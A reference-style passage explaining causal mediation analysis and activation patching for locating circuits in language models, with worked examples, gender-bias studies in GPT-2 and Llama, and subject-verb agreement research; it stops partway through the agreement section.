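# Causal mediation analysis for locating circuits in language models

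## Causal mediation analysis and how it is applied to a language model

Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. It developed in epidemiology and the statistics of causal inference. Since 2020, researchers have also used it on language models, the neural networks that predict the next word of a text. In this setting, the cause is a change in the input text, the outcome is the resulting change in the prediction, and the mediators are parts of the network. Researchers want to find which parts are responsible for a given behavior, such as making a verb agree with its subject or completing a sentence with the right city. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks.

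### Total, direct and indirect effects

The usual illustration comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA. A drug treats a disease but gives some patients a headache. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease or strengthen or weaken the drug. Comparing recovery with and without the drug gives its total effect, including any effect through aspirin. A manufacturer who wants to eliminate the headache side effect instead needs to know how well the drug would work if patients took only the aspirin they would have taken without the drug.

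*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defined the natural direct effect as the change in a patient's outcome when the patient is given the drug but aspirin is held at the level they would have taken untreated. For a controlled direct effect, the experimenter instead sets one aspirin dose for everybody. The two effects differ for a patient who takes aspirin only when treated and for whom the drug works only alongside aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because this patient would take no aspirin without the drug, but the controlled direct effect at a dose above zero is nonzero.

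The indirect effect had been harder to isolate. An experimenter can block the route through aspirin by holding aspirin fixed, but has no variable to hold fixed that would block the direct route from drug to disease. Pearl's solution was to withhold the drug and give the patient as much aspirin as they would have taken if they had received the drug, so that any change in recovery comes from the aspirin.

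In symbols, let x₀ be the reference value of the cause and x₁ its changed value. M(x) is the value the mediator takes when the cause is x, Y(x, m) is the outcome when the cause is x and the mediator is m, and E is the average over patients (or, later, over prompts). The total effect (TE), natural direct effect (NDE) and natural indirect effect (NIE) are then:

TE = E[Y(x₁, M(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀, M(x₀))]

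NDE = E[Y(x₁, M(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀, M(x₀))]

NIE = E[Y(x₀, M(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀, M(x₀))]

Each line has the same baseline and differs only in its first term. In the NDE and NIE, that term describes a mixed state, in which the cause has one value and the mediator has the value it would take if the cause had the other.

For example, suppose the outcome is 2x + 3m and the mediator m copies the cause x. When x is 0, the outcome is 0. Changing x to 1 and letting m follow gives a total effect (TE) of 5. Changing x to 1 while holding m at 0 gives a natural direct effect (NDE) of 2. Keeping x at 0 and setting m to 1 gives a natural indirect effect (NIE) of 3.

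In this example the NDE and NIE add up to the TE, and Pearl showed that they do so in any linear system. In general, the TE equals the NDE minus the NIE of the reverse change, from x₁ back to x₀. For the reverse NIE in the example, x stays at 1 and m returns to 0, so the outcome drops from 5 to 2, and the TE is again 2 − (−3) = 5. In a nonlinear system the forward and reverse indirect effects can differ in size, so the NDE and NIE need not sum to the TE.

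### Why a network is easier to study than a patient

Pearl built on the work of James Robins and Sander Greenland, who analyzed direct and indirect effects for epidemiology in 1992 and noticed why the natural versions are so hard to measure. To hold a treated patient's aspirin at its untreated level, someone must know that level, which requires observing the same patient both with and without treatment. Randomizing patients into two groups does not help, because each patient is still observed in only one condition. Statisticians call the general difficulty the fundamental problem of causal inference, and much of Pearl's paper concerns the assumptions under which ordinary data can replace the missing observation.

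A researcher can run a language model on a sentence, change a word and run it again, then create a mixed state by overwriting a value inside the network in one run with its value from the other. Nothing carries over between runs, so the researcher can compute the effect for each sentence directly instead of inferring it from observational data, which may be confounded. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) made this point in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, which applied Pearl's definitions to gender bias in language models, using prompts such as "The nurse said that" and treating neurons and attention heads as mediators. The average effect across sentences still depends on which sentences the researcher chose.

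In their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) trace the first interventions on neural networks to 2017 and 2018, when researchers forced single neurons on or off in image generators and altered the hidden states of older language models. They credit Vig's group with later making the approach popular, through a method that assigned a causal importance score to each neuron and attention head.

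### The parts of a transformer

The language models studied are transformers. A transformer first turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Much of the early work used GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers and 117 million parameters.

Each layer has an attention part and an MLP. The attention part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each copying information from earlier token positions to the current one. In "The keys to the cabinet", a head might copy information about "keys" to the last word, where the model has to predict a verb. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. The MLP is a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Its inner units, called MLP neurons, each produce a single number.

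Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it. If r is the vector at one position, a the attention output and m the MLP output, then layer i computes

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information to one another through it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into next-token probabilities.

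The additive design suits mediation analysis because a researcher can swap one head's contribution to the sum and leave the others unchanged. It also lets information bypass any single component. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the residual stream carries the output of earlier layers past any head or MLP that a researcher singles out, so every such mediator has a direct path running beside it.

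Researchers choose what to treat as the mediator. It can be a single neuron, an attention head, the whole output of an MLP, or a hidden state, meaning the full residual stream at one layer and position. It can also be a learned feature, which is a direction in activation space found by a separate network, often a sparse autoencoder, trained to reconstruct the activations from a few active elements. Mueller and Brinkmann note in their survey that neurons and heads are already part of the model and easy to enumerate, but human-interpretable quantities often do not correspond to single neurons, and finding units that match them requires additional methods.

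### Activation patching

The procedure for measuring an indirect effect in a transformer is now usually called activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher uses the procedure to find where in the model the landmark matters.

1. Choose a second prompt that differs only in the respect under study, here "The Louvre is in".
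2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations, the numbers that its components produce along the way.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but at one chosen place, say the output of one MLP, overwrite the activation with the saved one. The layers above compute their results from the altered value.
4. Compare the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" with those of the ordinary Colosseum run.
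5. Repeat for every other component of interest.

The result typically lies between the model's predictions for each prompt alone. A common measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus that of a chosen wrong one (here, "Rome" minus "Paris"). Many studies then express the shift in this difference as a share of the total effect of changing the prompt. For the mediator in the arithmetic example above, that share would be 3/5.

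In Pearl's terms, the Colosseum prompt is x₀, the Louvre prompt is x₁, and the patched component is the mediator. The patched run keeps the Colosseum prompt but gives the component the value it has under the Louvre prompt. The resulting change in the output is the component's NIE. To measure the NDE, the researcher would instead run the Louvre prompt with the component frozen at its Colosseum value.

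There are two directions in which to patch. The clean prompt is the one that produces the behavior under study, and the corrupted prompt is its altered counterpart. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run and tests whether that activation is sufficient to bring the behavior back. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run and tests whether the clean one was necessary. Written out, they measure:

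Denoising: Y(corrupted, M(clean)) − Y(corrupted, M(corrupted))

Noising: Y(clean, M(clean)) − Y(clean, M(corrupted))

If x₀ is the corrupted prompt and x₁ is the clean one, denoising gives the NIE as Pearl defined it. Noising gives TE − NDE, which by Pearl's general rule is the negative of the NIE for the reverse change, from x₁ to x₀. The two quantities are equal in a linear system but can differ in a transformer, which is nonlinear. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a convention from epidemiology in which "NIE" means the noising quantity and Pearl's NIE is called the "pure indirect effect", so papers that report an NIE may be reporting different quantities.

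Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between noising and denoising with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, because corrupting any of them breaks the completion. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already includes the result of the earlier steps, while restoring the head alone has no effect if "Peace" is still missing. A large denoising effect late in the network can therefore reflect computation done by earlier components.

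A patch also detects only what differs between the prompts. Swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of" can reveal components that handle the difference between the two people, but not whatever makes the model answer with a country, because that is the same in both runs. Patching the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation would instead show where the model represents the language. This selectivity is the method's main strength over cruder interventions, and it makes the results depend heavily on the choice of prompts.

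The names for these techniques overlap. "Interchange intervention" and "resample ablation" usually mean patching with values from another real prompt. "Causal tracing" is sometimes a synonym for denoising and sometimes means the version that corrupts the prompt with random noise, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the term. "Activation patching" can also include overwriting an activation with zeros or an average.

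### What a probe cannot show

Before interventions became common, the standard tool was the probing classifier, or probe. A probe is a small model trained to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but it doesn't show whether the network uses it.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tiny network in which a probe can decode a value from a unit that has no effect on the output. The network takes three numbers i, j and k and returns their sum. Its three internal units compute i + j, i + j + k and k, and the output is the value of the second unit. With inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe recovers i + j perfectly from the first unit, but patching shows that the network does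 not use that unit's value as an intermediate step and then add k. Replacing the 5 with an 11 from another input leaves the output at 9, while replacing the 9 with a different value changes the output.

The same mistake is easy to make with real transformers. Elhage and colleagues note that information stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it, so a probe on a late layer may detect information the model no longer uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which an intervention or another method then has to confirm. Studies that combined probes with interventions had mixed results. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviews one study that used a probe to alter activations and concluded that probes can find features the model uses, and another that erased the properties its probes had found and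 concluded that probes do not always find such features.

### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

Patching components one at a time only ranks them. The goal of most of the studies is to find a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components, and often of the connections between them, that carries out the behavior. When the model is described as a graph, the components are nodes and the connections are edges.

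To test a proposed circuit, researchers remove the contribution of every component outside it, which is called ablation, and check whether the behavior persists. Zero ablation sets a component's activation to zero, a value that has no special meaning in the network and may never occur in normal use. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a dataset. A third method uses the component's activation on another prompt. This is a form of noising, and its advantage is that the component does produce that value on some input.

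The share of performance that remains is the circuit's faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing circuit-finding methods, define it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the performance measure, usually the logit difference, N is the full network, C is the network with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the fully ablated one 0.5, and the circuit alone 3.3. Its faithfulness is 2.8/3.5, or 0.8. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model on this measure, and 0 that it does no better than nothing. Scores above 1 are possible, because some heads work against the correct answer and a circuit that omits them can outperform the model it came from. Not everyone uses the ratio. Vaidyanathan and colleagues,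 for example, subtract the circuit's score from the model's, so that in their paper 0 is the best result.

The whole network has a faithfulness of 1 by definition, so a faithfulness score means little without the circuit's size. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer a circuit that recovers 80% of the performance with 1% of the components to one that recovers 90% with 10%. Even when a circuit's score is high, the components outside it might also be able to perform the task. To check this, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also ablate the circuit, keep the rest of the network, and compute the same ratio. They call this ratio completeness, and it should be near 0.

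## Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues chose gender bias as their test case because earlier work suggested that language models represent gender in specific internal components. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Their measure of bias is the ratio

y = p(anti-stereotypical word) / p(stereotypical word)

The prediction follows the stereotype if y is below 1, and the model has no preference if y is 1. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" a probability of 22.4%, so y, the ratio of the two, was about 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, so y was about 13.1.

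Pearl defined his effects as differences. Because y varies greatly from prompt to prompt, Vig and colleagues divided each difference by the baseline value. The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is then

TE = 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

They scaled the natural direct and indirect effects in the same way, dividing the y of each mixed state by 0.14 and subtracting 1.

The total effect of 92.6 reflects ordinary knowledge of English as well as gender bias. The word "man" is male by definition, while "nurse" is female only by stereotype, so a model with no stereotype about nurses should still predict "he" after "man". Such a model would have a y of 1 for the nurse prompt. If its y for the man prompt were still 13.1, its total effect would be 12.1. The indirect effects are derived from the same measure, so they also mix the stereotype with knowledge of English.

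### Prompts, models and total effects

The nurse prompt belongs to the Professions set, which combines 17 templates (such as "The … said that" and "The … cried because") with 169 professions to give 2,873 prompts. The replacement word is "man" for stereotypically female professions and "woman" for stereotypically male ones. The total effects exclude words such as "actress" and "monk", whose gender is part of their meaning.

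Two other datasets, Winobias and Winogender, test how a model interprets a pronoun. One Winobias prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits if "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" fits if "she" is the farmer. Here y is the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring", and the intervention changes "she" to "he".

These datasets are small, with 160 usable examples in the Winobias development set and 44 in Winogender. For the main results, Vig and colleagues also dropped every example with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of those with a positive one. In GPT-2 small, this left 87 of the 160 Winobias examples and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. The results for attention heads therefore describe prompts on which the model already showed the expected bias.

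The models were GPT-2 in five sizes, plus a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights as a control.

| Model | Parameters | TE, Winobias | TE, Winogender | TE, Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, random weights | 117M | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Distilled | 82M | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.86 |
| Small | 117M | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.28 |
| Medium | 345M | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.95 |
| Large | 774M | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.86 |
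| XL | 1,558M | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.22 |

The effects in the random model are much smaller, so the bias comes from training. Vig and colleagues concluded that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias. This fits the pronoun datasets fairly well, although the Winogender effect stops growing after the large model. It doesn't fit the Professions dataset, where the smallest model has a larger effect than every other model except XL. Professions that people rated as more strongly gendered tended to have larger effects, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.45 between the ratings and the logarithm of the total effect.

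The paper also splits the Professions results by stereotype. For GPT-2 small, it reports a total effect of 129 for female professions and 15 for male ones, which Vig and colleagues attribute to narrower stereotypes about women's work. The two labels may be swapped. For the overall average to be 112, the group with the effect of 129 must make up about 85% of the data, but the paper lists 130 male professions and only 29 female ones.

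### Ten heads and 4% of the neurons

Vig and colleagues used Winobias and Winogender to study attention heads. The mediator was a head's attention weights, which determine how much information the head takes from each earlier word. They ran the "she" prompt while giving one head the weights it had on the "he" prompt, and repeated this for every head.

A few attention heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest. To find how many heads were needed to match the effect of patching all of them, Vig and colleagues built a set greedily, at each step adding the head that increased the joint effect most. In GPT-2 small, ten of the 144 heads were enough on Winobias, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. Most of the remaining heads contributed little and many reduced the effect, which helps explain how so few could match the full set. The concentration was similar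 in the distilled, medium and large models, where 6% to 8% of heads were enough on Winobias and 4% to 5% on Winogender.

The three strongest heads in GPT-2 small had different attention patterns in the paper's illustrated example. Head 10 in layer 5 attended to the stereotypical candidate for the pronoun, and head 8 in the same layer attended to the words just after that candidate. Head 6 in layer 4 attended to the other candidate.

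The neuron experiments used the Professions dataset. A "neuron" in this study is one coordinate of the hidden state at the position of the profession word, not an inner unit of an MLP. Patching the top 4% of neurons in GPT-2 small matched the effect of patching all of them. Of that top 4%, 57% were in layers 0 (the word embedding) and 1.

The head results thus point to the middle of the network and the neuron results to its beginning, but the two experiments used different tasks and token positions. The neuron experiment patches the position of the changed word. Replacing the whole embedding there is the same as replacing "nurse" with "man", so it produces the full effect before the network has computed anything. In the head experiment, the changed word is the pronoun at the end of the prompt, and the continuation depends on which earlier noun the model connects it to. That connection requires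 attention from the final position to the nouns. The results are compatible, but they can't be combined to place gender bias in a particular layer.

In a gender-neutral version of the neuron experiment, with "person" as the replacement word and "they" as the measured continuation, the effects in GPT-2 medium were spread much more evenly across the layers. Vig and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had no distinct representation of gender-neutral reference. They also noted that the experiment could not distinguish singular from plural "they".

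### The claim of synergy

Vig and colleagues then compared the sum of the separate indirect effects with the effect of patching everything at once. For neurons, the sum was 4.0 and the joint effect 112.3 in GPT-2 small, and 2.9 and 225.2 in GPT-2 XL. They concluded that neurons amplify one another's effects. For attention heads, the sum differed from the joint effect by only 0.7% to 11.3%, and they concluded that heads work mostly independently.

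The ratio measure can produce both results without any synergy. The following arithmetic is this reference's own. Suppose that ten components each multiply y by 1.6, whatever the others do. Each has an indirect effect of 0.6, so the separate effects sum to 6. Patching all ten multiplies y by 1.6¹⁰, or about 110, so the joint effect is about 109. The gap is much smaller when the effects are small. If ten heads each multiply y by 1.02, their separate effects sum to 0.20 and their joint effect is 0.22, a difference of about 9%. The total effect in GPT-2 small is about 450 times larger on Professions than on Winobias, so independent multipliers would give a large gap for neurons and a small one for heads.

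Compounding within a single prompt can't explain the whole gap. If the separate effects of independent multipliers sum to 4.0, their joint effect is at most e⁴ − 1, or about 54. But the published figures are averages, and compounding lets prompts with large effects dominate the average joint effect. If the separate effects summed to 2 on half the prompts and 6 on the other half, the average sum would still be 4, but the average joint effect could reach 204. The data are therefore consistent with no synergy, but they don't rule synergy out.

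A logarithmic scale would give a fairer test, because independent multipliers add on that scale. On Professions prompts, the logarithm of y is the logit difference between the two pronouns. Vig and colleagues repeated several analyses of total effects and of the indirect effects of heads and layers with other measures, one of them logarithmic, and found broadly the same pattern across heads and layers. They did not repeat the comparison between summed and joint neuron effects.

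### Adding the direct and indirect effects

The direct and indirect effects of the attention heads nearly added up to the total effect, both for the ten strongest heads in GPT-2 small and for all heads together in each model size. Vig and colleagues showed that the effects add up exactly if patching a head changes y by the same amount under the "she" prompt as under the "he" prompt. They plotted the two changes against each other for all heads and Winobias examples. The fitted line had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an R² of 0.78, so the condition held well on average but less well in individual cases.

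They called this surprising for such a nonlinear model. It is less surprising for GPT-2 small, where the total effect is only 0.25, because a smooth function is close to linear over small changes. In every model except the distilled one, the heads together accounted for more than half of the total effect. The rest may come from the word representations. The word "he" might make "was caring" less likely whichever profession came before.

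The neuron experiment can't test the decomposition in the same way. Patching all the neurons is equivalent to replacing the profession word, so the joint indirect effect equals the total effect and the direct effect is zero by construction.

The findings about heads also held in Transformer-XL and XLNet, which, like GPT-2, predict text from left to right. They held less well in BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which are masked models, trained to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. Masked models have no single obvious way to score a two-word continuation, so Vig and colleagues tried six. The total effect in the large version of BERT on Winobias ranged from 0.30 to 0.95 across these methods, and only some of them showed a clear concentration in its heads. For neurons, none of the five models showed GPT-2's sharp drop after the embedding layer.

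### Different heads on different prompts

*Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (Chintam, Beloch and colleagues, 2023) looked for the heads that matter on the Professions task, again in GPT-2 small. It used the same 17 templates with a longer list of 299 professions, and patched each head's output at the last position, where the model predicts the pronoun.

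They compared three ways of choosing heads. With Vig's mediation analysis, they kept the ten heads with the largest indirect effects. ACDC automatically tests the connections between components and removes those that can be ablated without changing performance. Their own method, DiffMask+, learns a weight for every head at once, searching for a small set of heads whose replacement changes the predicted pronoun as much as possible and other predictions as little as possible.

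Five of the top ten heads were the same under all three methods. Most of the selected heads were in the last four layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found theirs in the middle layers. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the dataset explains the difference, because Vig's head experiments used pronoun interpretation instead of professions. This is plausible because on Professions a head has to carry gender from the profession to the end of the prompt. But Chintam's team also patched the heads' outputs, whereas Vig's team had patched attention weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the dataset.

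They then tested whether these heads were useful targets for reducing bias. They fine-tuned selected parts of the model on natural sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, leaving the other parameters unchanged. The table gives the percentage improvement over the original model, averaged over five runs. Negative numbers mean the model got worse, and an asterisk marks p < 0.05. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, and CrowS-Pairs tests for gender stereotypes beyond occupations.

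| Part trained | Perplexity | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | −44.2 | −1.4 | 4.6* | 2.3 |
| Ten random heads | −17.0 | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Ten heads from mediation analysis | −16.6 | 3.5* | 1.4 | 1.9* |
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | −17.5 | 4.8* | 0.9 | 2.9* |
| Last four attention layers | −12.6 | −0.2 | 4.2* | 3.2* |

Training attention heads chosen by their causal effect clearly worked better than training randomly chosen heads on CrowS-Pairs, but not on WinoBias, where training the full model or the last four attention layers gave the best results. Training the selected heads raised perplexity about as much as training random ones, so the smaller increase compared with full training came from changing fewer parameters rather than from how the heads were chosen.

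In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) ranked connections between components instead of whole heads, using a fast gradient-based estimate of patching. They studied GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and Llama-2, a later model from Meta. One of their gender prompts is "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded". They replaced "doctor" with "broadcaster" because the models' predictions for "broadcaster" were the most gender-neutral. Neither "doctor" nor "broadcaster" is gendered by definition, so this contrast avoids the problem with "nurse" and "man".

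In GPT-2 small, the important connections clustered in layers 2 to 6, which is again a different location. They were also much less concentrated than ten heads out of 144. It took up to 40% of the top-ranked connections to cut the bias measure by 90% in GPT-2 small and Llama-2, and 60% in GPT-2 large. Chandna and colleagues measured bias as the total probability of male words among the ten most likely next words. This measure ignores female words, so a connection that raised male and female words equally would count as biased.

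The important connections for two gender prompts with different meanings ("did a mistake" and "did a miracle") overlapped substantially, but those for gender bias and nationality bias overlapped little. The important connections also changed when the researchers fine-tuned the models on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the test prompts.

Replacing the activations on the connections ranked as most important for gender bias reduced that bias by 20% to 22% in GPT-2 small and by 25% to 29% in Llama-2. In Llama-2, it also reduced performance by 6% to 7% on a test of grammatical judgment and by 4% to 6% on finding names in text. In GPT-2 large, the same intervention affected grammatical judgment more than bias, reducing performance on the grammar test by 6% to 10% and gender bias by only 1% to 3%.

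### Neurons that affect everything

Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, found a more extreme case in Llama-7B. They ranked attention heads by how much each head's output directly raised the probability of the predicted word, and then by how much the bias fell when they set the head's parameters to zero. The two top-20 lists had only four heads in common.

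Yu and Ananiadou then traced individual neurons on "The nurse is a", where the model favors "woman" over "man", and "The guard is a", where it favors "man". Some neurons, which they call gender neurons, had values with opposite signs on the two prompts. One in layer 18 had a value of −0.41 for the nurse and 0.38 for the guard, and a positive value made words such as "himself" and "gentleman" more likely.

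Other neurons, called general neurons, were active at the start token, a marker before the first word of every prompt. Setting two of them to zero cut the model's accuracy on reading comprehension from 63.5% to 31.5%, and on arithmetic from 51.9% to 7.5%. Yet both ranked among the ten most important neurons for gender bias across 1,000 prompts.

Activation patching between the nurse and guard prompts would not have selected these neurons. In a model that reads from left to right, the start token cannot receive information from later words, so its activations are identical in the two prompts and swapping them changes nothing. Setting a neuron to zero can change the output even when its activation is the same in both prompts, so a component can appear important for bias because the model needs it to predict any word.

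Yu and Ananiadou excluded neurons at the start token and kept 50 of the remaining candidates after testing their effect on both bias and arithmetic. Editing these 50 neurons left reading comprehension at 63.5% and arithmetic at 52.0%, but raised the score on StereoSet, a stereotype test on which an ideal model scores 100, only from 58.5 to 61.6. An earlier selection method reached 70.4 on StereoSet but left arithmetic at 2.0%.

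### Stereotypes and factual gender

An edit should preserve legitimate knowledge of gender as well as arithmetic. Veloso and Schütze (2026) tested for this in *GKnow* by building a dataset that separates factual prompts, such as "The sister is nice, isn't", from stereotyped ones, such as "The nurse is nice, isn't". The expected next word is "she" in both, but only "sister" is female by definition. The full dataset has 91,490 prompts, of which they used 6,992.

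For each kind of prompt, they searched Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.8, again using gradients to estimate the effects of patching. They then tested each circuit on the other kinds of prompt. In Llama, the circuit for predicting gender from a stereotyped subject ("The nurse identifies as") had a faithfulness of 1.0 on prompts with a pronoun ("She identifies as"). Circuits for factually gendered nouns such as "sister" also worked well on stereotyped prompts.

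All the tasks in this comparison involve gender, and circuits transferred fairly well even between different types of prediction. Circuits for predicting a gender word recovered an average of 77% of performance on gender-word tasks and 73% on pronoun tasks. Part of what the circuits share may be general machinery for predicting the next word, so these results alone don't prove that the model uses the same gender information for stereotypes and facts.

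The neuron experiments are more direct. Veloso and Schütze selected the neurons that contributed most to stereotyped predictions, ablated them, and measured the effect on both kinds of prompt. The table shows the probability of the expected gender before and after they ablated 50 neurons, as a percentage of the total probability of the expected word, its opposite and a neutral word.

| Model and ablation | Stereotyped prompts | Factual prompts |
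|---|---|---|
| Llama, top neurons at zero | 67.7 → 47.0 | 91.5 → 79.9 |
| Llama, top neurons at their average | 67.7 → 61.5 | 91.5 → 88.2 |
| Olmo, top neurons at their average | 63.7 → 49.8 | 90.1 → 57.5 |
| Llama, random neurons at zero | 67.7 → 67.7 | 91.5 → 91.5 |
| Llama, stereotype-only neurons at zero | 67.7 → 68.0 | 91.5 → 91.8 |

Factual gender declined along with the stereotype, and in Olmo it declined more. Deleting 50 random neurons had no measurable effect, so the damage depended on which neurons were deleted.

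Even the apparent success in the first row is doubtful. Most of the probability lost by the stereotyped answer went to the neutral word, which rose from 3.4% to 29.2%, while the opposite gender also fell slightly. The ratio of the expected to the opposite gender, computed from these averages, fell only from 2.3 to 2.0 on stereotyped prompts, but from 12.8 to 6.5 on factual ones. By a measure like Vig's, the ablation weakened the factual association between "sister" and "she" more than the stereotyped association between "nurse" and "she".

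The last row shows the result of the obvious remedy, deleting only neurons that appear in the stereotyped ranking and not in the factual ones. This barely changed the probabilities and did not reverse any predictions. At least among the neurons this method ranks highly, no separate set stored the stereotypes.

The components that mediate gender bias can also help the model use gender correctly, and a patching experiment that replaces "nurse" with "man" can't distinguish the two roles. Finding these components is therefore not enough to justify deleting them. Retraining them may do less harm. When Chintam and colleagues fine-tuned the heads they had selected, GPT-2 small's accuracy on a test of gender agreement barely changed, but the improvements on bias tests were below 5%.

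Any intervention to reduce gender bias also needs to be tested on words that are gendered by definition, such as "sister". On a benchmark made up only of stereotyped sentences, a lower probability of "she" after "nurse" would count as progress, even if the probability of "she" after "sister" had fallen just as much.

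## Subject-verb agreement

Subject-verb agreement has a correct answer, unlike the choice of a pronoun after "nurse". After "The key to the cabinets", English requires "is", so the measured effects don't mix a stereotype with legitimate knowledge. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinets", would wrongly choose "are". Researchers call a noun like "cabinets" an attractor.

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson et al., 2021) applied Vig's method to sentences of this kind and concluded that GPT-2 has two distinct mechanisms for agreement, one of which is active only when the verb directly follows its subject.

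### Swapping the number of the subject

Their intervention, called swap-number, turns a singular subject into a plural one or the reverse and leaves every other word alone. The measure is again a ratio of two probabilities:

y = p(verb form that is wrong for the original subject) / p(verb form that is right for it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "The key to the cabinets" a model gives "is" a probability of 20% and "are" a probability of 5%. Then y, the probability of "are" divided by that of "is", is 0.25. After "The keys to the cabinets", the model gives "is" 1% and "are" 30%, so y is 30. The total effect is 30/0.25 − 1 = 119. If patching one neuron with its value from the plural prompt raises y from 0.25 to 0.30, that neuron's indirect effect is 0.30/0.25 − 1 = 0.2.

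If a model made the verb agree with the nearest noun, y would be the same for both prompts, since "cabinets" doesn't change, and the total effect would be 0. But a large total effect doesn't guarantee correct grammar. If "cabinets" made "are" eight times more likely relative to "is" in both prompts, the two values of y would be 2 and 240. The total effect would still be 119, but the model would now give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The key to the cabinets".

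For this reason, Finlayson and colleagues also computed a grammaticality margin, the probability of the right form divided by that of the wrong one, separately for singular and plural subjects. In the first version of the example, the margins are 4 for "key" and 30 for "keys". The total effect for a pair of prompts is the product of the two margins, minus 1.

They tested six sentence structures:

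| Structure | Example | Between subject and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The athlete confuses | nothing |
| Within a relative clause | The friend that the lawyers like | nothing |
| Across one adverb | The kids gently admire | one adverb |
| Across two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately avoids | two adverbs |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars approves | an attractor |
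| Across a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love confuses | an attractor and a verb |

They sampled 300 prompts from templates for each structure. They avoided real text because a model might have memorized some of its word combinations during training. They tested the five sizes of GPT-2 that Vig's group had used, plus Transformer-XL and XLNet.

### How strongly the models prefer the right verb

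When the verb directly followed its subject, the total effects in GPT-2 were between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on model size, compared with the effects for gender bias, which had been below 250. If the singular and plural margins were equal, a total effect of 1,000 would mean the right form was about 32 times as likely as the wrong one, and 5,000 would mean about 71 times. In models with random weights, the effects were close to zero.

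Adverbs between subject and verb raised the total effect. Finlayson and colleagues suspected that an adverb signals that a verb is coming, and they found that adverbs made both verb forms more likely, the correct one more so. Attractor phrases lowered the total effect. A constant pull toward the plural would cancel out, as in the example above, so these phrases must also weaken the subject's influence. Distance alone doesn't explain the difference between adverbs and attractor phrases, because "openly and deliberately" and "behind the cars" both put three words between subject and verb.

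In GPT-2 Medium, the margin was higher for plural subjects than for singular ones in every structure, even when the attractor was singular. One possible reason is that the model treats the plural as a default, since English adds an ending only to the third-person singular verb.

The total effects did not grow steadily with model size. The two smallest models had the largest effects in sentences with adverbs, and GPT-2 Medium had the largest in most sentences with attractors. Earlier studies had found that larger models choose the right verb more often. The two results are compatible because accuracy measures how often a model prefers the right form, while the total effect measures how strongly. The total effect is also an average of ratios, so it depends heavily on the few prompts with the most extreme ratios.

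### Two curves of neuron effects

The claim of two mechanisms is based on the indirect effects of neurons. As in Vig's study, a neuron is one coordinate of the hidden state. For each layer, Finlayson and colleagues averaged the indirect effects of the 5% of neurons with the largest effects, then plotted these averages from the bottom layer to the top.

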